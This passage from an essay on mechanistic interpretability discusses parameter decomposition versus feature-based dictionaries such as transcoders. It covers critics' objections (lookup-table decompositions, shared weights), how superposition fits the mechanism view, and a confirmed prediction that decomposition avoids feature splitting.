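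Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. The post does say that these early ideas "certainly do not yet constitute" a third wave. He agreed that the approach keeps most second-wave ideas, since he and his colleagues designed it to solve the second wave's problems. He still expected it to reduce confusion about words such as "feature" and "circuit".

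Cao and colleagues have since strengthened Shai's case by showing that a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, is a special case of their formulation of parameter decomposition. But one part of Sharkey's argument doesn't carry over to this formulation. Parameter components have to add up to a fixed set of weights, whereas researchers can keep adding latents to a dictionary without limit. From this, Sharkey concluded that a decomposition can't have missing mechanisms, only components that are less minimal or simple than they should be.

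Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers could explain many of the components but not a large one. The unexplained component would then have replaced the missing features. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case. One could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen to give the right output, and then add one more that makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is faithful and needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table. To exclude it, they require that the output stay the same when any combination of unnecessary components is removed.

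The leftover in their language model is small, since removing it raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. The commenter's worry was still reasonable, because subcomponents can add up to the right weights without being an explanation of them, and the model loses much of its performance when only the necessary subcomponents remain.

A third commenter, who was otherwise enthusiastic, asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms both need the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 2, two components can't each contain all of it, because they would add up to 4. The method could put the shared weight in its own component, which both mechanisms would use. But if most weights are shared this way, the components will no longer match the mechanisms, and in the worst case the only valid component is the whole network.

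### What happens to superposition

Parameter decomposition keeps the superposition hypothesis but treats mechanisms, rather than features, as the units. In the pentagon network, the five components write along five overlapping directions in two dimensions, so a researcher who starts from the weights finds the same superposition as one who starts from the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns so that their method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Even if mechanisms replaced features as the units, superposition would still explain how mechanisms share space.

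The 2026 decomposition doesn't confirm that account in a language model, though. It found roughly 10,000 subcomponents across 24 matrices, or about 415 per matrix, although the method allowed about 1,600. Each matrix could hold 768 without any overlap. Thousands of subcomponents read from or write to the same 768-dimensional residual stream, where their directions must overlap, but several may handle the same feature. The mechanisms the decomposition misses could also be the rare ones, for which superposition is most useful.

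### A prediction of its own

The mechanism proposal has led to one prediction that the feature account did not. In January 2025 Braun and colleagues predicted that parameter decomposition would not suffer from feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues first tested this by inserting a matrix that copies its input into the middle of the pentagon network. The method used two of the 20 subcomponents allowed for that matrix, the fewest that can sum to it. In 2026 they ran four decompositions of the language model, the largest with eight times as many subcomponents available as the smallest. The number of subcomponents in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active latents in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to transcoder size.

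Researchers made this prediction in advance and then confirmed it, which is what Lakatos asked for. But the prediction is mainly about the method, whose rules are meant to prevent splitting. A constant number of subcomponents also doesn't show that each run found the same ones.

Language models place the days of the week on a circle, which would allow a more direct comparison. If the days are seven separate features, the weights that read the circle might divide into seven subcomponents, each necessary for one day. If the circle is a single feature because one mechanism uses all of it, there should be two subcomponents, both necessary for nearly every day. Braun and colleagues left multidimensional mechanisms for future work. Mistral 7B, which uses its circle to work out dates, is about the size of the largest model that Cao and colleagues studied.
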